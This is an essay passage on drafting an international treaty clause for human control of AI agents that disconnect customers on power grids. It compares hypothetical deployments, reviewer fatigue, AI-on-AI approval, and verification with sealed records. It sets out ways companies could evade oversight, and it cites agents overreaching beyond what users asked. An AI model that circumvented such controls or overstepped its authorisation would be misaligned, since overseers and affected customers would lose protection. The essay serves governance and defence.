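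The detailed clause specifies evidence as well as time because people can work hard at checking and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on tasks where people tended to find the defects as on tasks where they did not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it.

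### Three deployments

In a hypothetical example, three grid companies each run an agent that takes 6,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, and one action in 1,000 is faulty.

- **Deployment A:** During a power shortage, the agent disconnects business premises one at a time, and one employee approves every disconnection. A fault means that the agent has picked a building that should keep its power, such as a clinic. The company can restore the power, but it cannot undo an interrupted operation.
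- **Deployment B:** The agent adjusts how much power individual solar sites may feed into the grid, by up to 50 kilowatts at a time. Nobody approves the changes. If a change pushes the voltage out of its safe range, separate equipment restores the old limit within ten minutes.
- **Deployment C:** The agent makes the same disconnections as in A, but a second AI approves them. An employee reads a summary at the end of the day.

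In A, the employee has eight hours for 6,000 requests, or 4.8 seconds each. Six of the disconnections are faulty. If the employee catches half of them, three buildings wrongly lose power.

The employee would probably catch fewer than half of the faults. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Those who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond what the user had asked for. Each person saw only 18 actions, seven of which went too far, so they had far more reason to stay alert than an employee who meets one fault in 1,000. If the employee did only as well as Anthropic's paid testers, they would catch about one of the six faults.

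An attacker could deliberately make this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests. The company might not notice, because review can fail long before a particular mistake gets through, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

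| Deployment | Faults in one shift | Level clause | Detailed clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one person approves 6,000 disconnections | Six occur, and three get through. | Permitted | Forbidden, because 4.8 seconds is less than two minutes |
| B: nobody approves small, reversible changes | Six occur, and the equipment undoes all six. | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C: a second AI approves 6,000 disconnections | Six occur, and the second AI may or may not catch them. | Depends on whether "supervisor" can mean software | Forbidden, because no person decides |

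The level clause permits the deployment that cuts off three buildings and forbids B, whose mistakes hardly matter. If each of the six faults in B blocked 50 kilowatts of solar power for the full ten minutes, the total loss would be 50 kilowatt-hours, about enough to charge one electric car.

Under the detailed clause, the employee in deployment A could decide on at most 240 disconnections in a shift. Deciding on all 6,000 would take 200 hours, or a full shift for 25 people working without a break. The company would have to hire those people, disconnect far fewer premises or find reversible ways to save power. Deployment B complies because its 750 changes an hour add up to at most 37.5 megawatts.

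The result for C under the level clause depends on the word "supervisor". The company could point to Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, on which an agent's user can be another AI. Replacing "supervisor" with "a person" would help, but an employee could then approve the second AI's instructions every morning, and the company could argue that this approval covered everything the second AI let through. The detailed clause requires a decision on each disconnection, and an evening summary is too late for the clinic.

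C might still be safer than A. If the second AI caught five of the six faults, one building would wrongly lose power instead of three. That catch rate is plausible, since Anthropic's automated classifier did slightly better in its experiment. But a checker that relies on the same evidence as the agent gives no independent assurance, as *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) argues about AI agents on electricity grids. If both programs use the same outdated customer list, both may mistake the clinic for a warehouse, and an employee who saw only that list would make the same mistake.

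Countries that cared only about the number of errors might therefore permit C if the second AI had its own sources and did well in tests. The detailed clause would prohibit C even then. It rests partly on the view that a person should answer for each decision to cut off someone's power, and not everyone will think that accountability is worth having two more clinics cut off.

Both clauses could also do harm when delay is dangerous. If a large power station fails, preventing a wider blackout may require disconnecting customers within seconds. Under the detailed clause, the agent does nothing if no person decides, which leaves the disconnection to conventional protection equipment. That fits CISA's advice to keep conventional automation or manual control as a fallback, but it works only if the equipment can handle the failure.

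*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) addresses the same problem for weapons that intercept missiles. It proposes exempting such weapons if people are at risk and cannot react in time. But where a human decision is possible, the weapon should wait for one until safety requires it to fire. A grid agent could likewise ask for a decision and wait until the last moment at which a disconnection would still prevent the blackout. The countries could add this exception to either clause, though the level clause would then no longer be short.

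### Three ways around the clauses

A company could evade the level clause by splitting its agent in two. An AI program recommends disconnections, which puts it at level 4, and a simple script carries out every recommendation. The AI changes no settings and the script is not an AI agent, so the company could claim that the clause applies to neither, even though no person approves the disconnections. The countries could prevent this by grading everything from the first reading to the switch as one system, as ExxonMobil's reviewers did with their data-repair agent.

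A company could also partly evade the detailed clause by splitting up a large change. It could divide a 40-megawatt change into eight changes of 5 megawatts and stay within the limit for a single action. The hourly limit of 50 megawatts would stop it from doing the same with 80 megawatts, unless it divided the work among subsidiaries that each claimed a separate 50-megawatt limit. The hourly limit should therefore apply to each region of the grid rather than to each company.

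Banks have long faced a similar problem with customers who split large payments into small ones. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, presents the monitoring of bank transactions as the closest of three comparisons. Two of the lessons are that regulators have to keep adjusting the amounts that trigger a report, and that countries have to cooperate to address evasion across borders.

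Merging tasks may be a bigger threat to the detailed clause. In A, the company could group its 6,000 premises into 200 blocks of 30 and count disconnecting a block as one action. At two minutes per block, the employee could decide on all 200 in six hours and 40 minutes. That leaves four seconds for each of the premises, even less than before. The clause would also have to limit how many customers one decision can cover.

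A company could also change its settings after an inspection. An inspector might watch the agent wait for approval on Monday, and an engineer might turn off the approval requirement on Tuesday. The level clause requires no records, so the next inspector may find nothing wrong. The detailed clause requires a record of a decision for every disconnection, which makes the change harder to hide as long as the recording continues.

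A government might end the recording. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses tamper-resistant devices that could monitor military systems, and notes that a country could stop the verification and break its commitment at any moment. A device that enforced the rule would be more reliable. On a grid, it could keep a switch closed until it received an authorised person's code. But engineers could lose control of the switch if the device failed or an attacker got into it, so grid companies would have good reasons to resist such a device.

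A company could avoid an AI supplier's monitoring by downloading a model and running it on its own computers or in another country. Ansari points out that there is no shared monitoring of models run on a user's own machine. Ansari also found that none of twenty methods for overseeing AI models in use was adequate against a highly capable government that deploys the model itself.

Neither clause makes an exception for models that run elsewhere. But an inspector who cannot find the model can check more under the detailed clause, because the grid company has to keep the records and the switches stay where they are. The company might pretend that an employee entered the model's commands. CISA recommends logs that identify an AI system separately from any human user, but these help only if the company labels the system honestly. The countries could remove the incentive to lie by covering every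 automated change, whatever the technology, as Article 22 of the GDPR does for decisions about people. They would then have to list the conventional devices that may keep working.

### What an inspector could check

The most useful proposal for checking human control concerns remotely operated weapons. Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists working with a campaign group for robot arms control, considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, so they proposed checking after a particular attack whether a person had ordered it.

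1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's commands and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the responsible commander each have a personal code, perhaps on a physical key, without which the weapon does not work.
2. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to examination, turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
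3. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the hash from the console.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. The government keeps the full records.
5. If inspectors suspect a violation, they ask for the record of that attack, check it against its hash and confirm that the command came before the shot.

A grid company could put one box in the control room and another beside the switches. Software could then compare the times of all 6,000 disconnections with the times of the decisions and flag any disconnection without an earlier decision. In A, every disconnection would follow a decision, so an inspector applying the level clause would have to report full compliance, while one applying the detailed clause would see that the decisions were 4.8 seconds apart.

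In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn of this problem in general terms. Even if inspectors can reliably verify a technical rule, somebody still has to show that it achieves its purpose.

An inspector has to open the records to check what the employee saw. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, lists what a record of a human decision should contain, including the person's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision and its time. Nobody could read 6,000 such records after every shift, but a sample can reveal frequent problems. If one record in 20 shows that the employee saw only the agent's own screen, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only six of the 6,000 records show this, the chance falls to about 6%.

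A hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate when sealed or that the employee was paying attention. Gubrud and Altmann also admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. Planted errors, as in the example of the clerk's supplier payments, would test attention better, provided that approving one could not operate a real switch.

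Newer work on verifying AI agreements is less helpful here because most of it concerns huge data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for computations that use thousands of AI chips over several months: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A grid agent may need only a tiny fraction of that computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements through hardware, leaves out consumer chips.

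The layers that depend on people are the easiest to transfer. Colleagues in a control room would know if one person was approving 6,000 disconnections a shift, and Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. Inspections would help too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, so the grid would still need something like the glass boxes between visits.

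AI suppliers could also provide evidence by digitally signing the commands their models issue. Ansari considers this one of the more promising tools for a treaty, and two of the four large suppliers in the study already offer a form of it. At present, only the supplier can use the signature to confirm that its model produced an output and that nobody has changed it since. The signature also would not show whether a person had approved the command, and a company that downloaded its model could issue commands without one.

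### Whether countries would accept the longer clause

The level clause has two sentences, and governments could sign it without settling what a supervisor is. The detailed clause would give them at least ten things to argue about. As with the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons, they could weaken it phrase by phrase, for example by replacing "two minutes" with "sufficient time" and deleting the requirement for independent evidence. The result might be no stronger than the level clause and harder to understand.

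Companies can also design their agents to stay just under each limit. An agent with a 5-megawatt limit will make many changes of 4.9 megawatts, and an action whose effects take nine and a half minutes to reverse needs no human decision. The countries could add a general ban on arranging actions to avoid the limits, but enforcing it would require judging a company's intentions, which a treaty body, unlike a national court, often cannot do.

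These are serious drawbacks, but the short clause only postpones most of the arguments. The countries would still have to decide whether C was legal, and they would do so after a company had built it and a government had a reason to defend it.

Gubrud and Altmann favoured starting with a short ban. Governments would first declare that they would not develop, test, produce or use fully autonomous weapons, which would set a norm and gain time. They would add detailed limits as they learned more, through a process written into the treaty. The central obligation Gubrud and Altmann proposed requires a responsible person to select the target and decide to attack for each use of force, and it does not use a level of automation.

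The same approach produces a third clause for the grid, as short as the first: "No AI agent may disconnect a customer until an authorised person has decided on that disconnection." This clause permits B and forbids C without using a scale. It would still permit A, because the employee does, in a sense, make 6,000 decisions. The rules on time and evidence are therefore still needed.

The countries could put those rules in an annex that a technical committee updates, much as regulators adjust the reporting thresholds for banks. Each country's regulator would then apply the rules to its own companies. Ansari thinks a treaty is a poor way to control how each AI agent is set up, but a national regulator can at least require such controls.

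Countries may never agree on an annex that is left for later. More than 13 years after Gubrud and Altmann wrote, governments have agreed to neither the short ban on autonomous weapons nor the detailed limits. The grid treaty could reduce this risk by including strict figures that apply from the first day and stay in force until the countries agree on others. A government that disliked the two-minute minimum would then have to negotiate a replacement.
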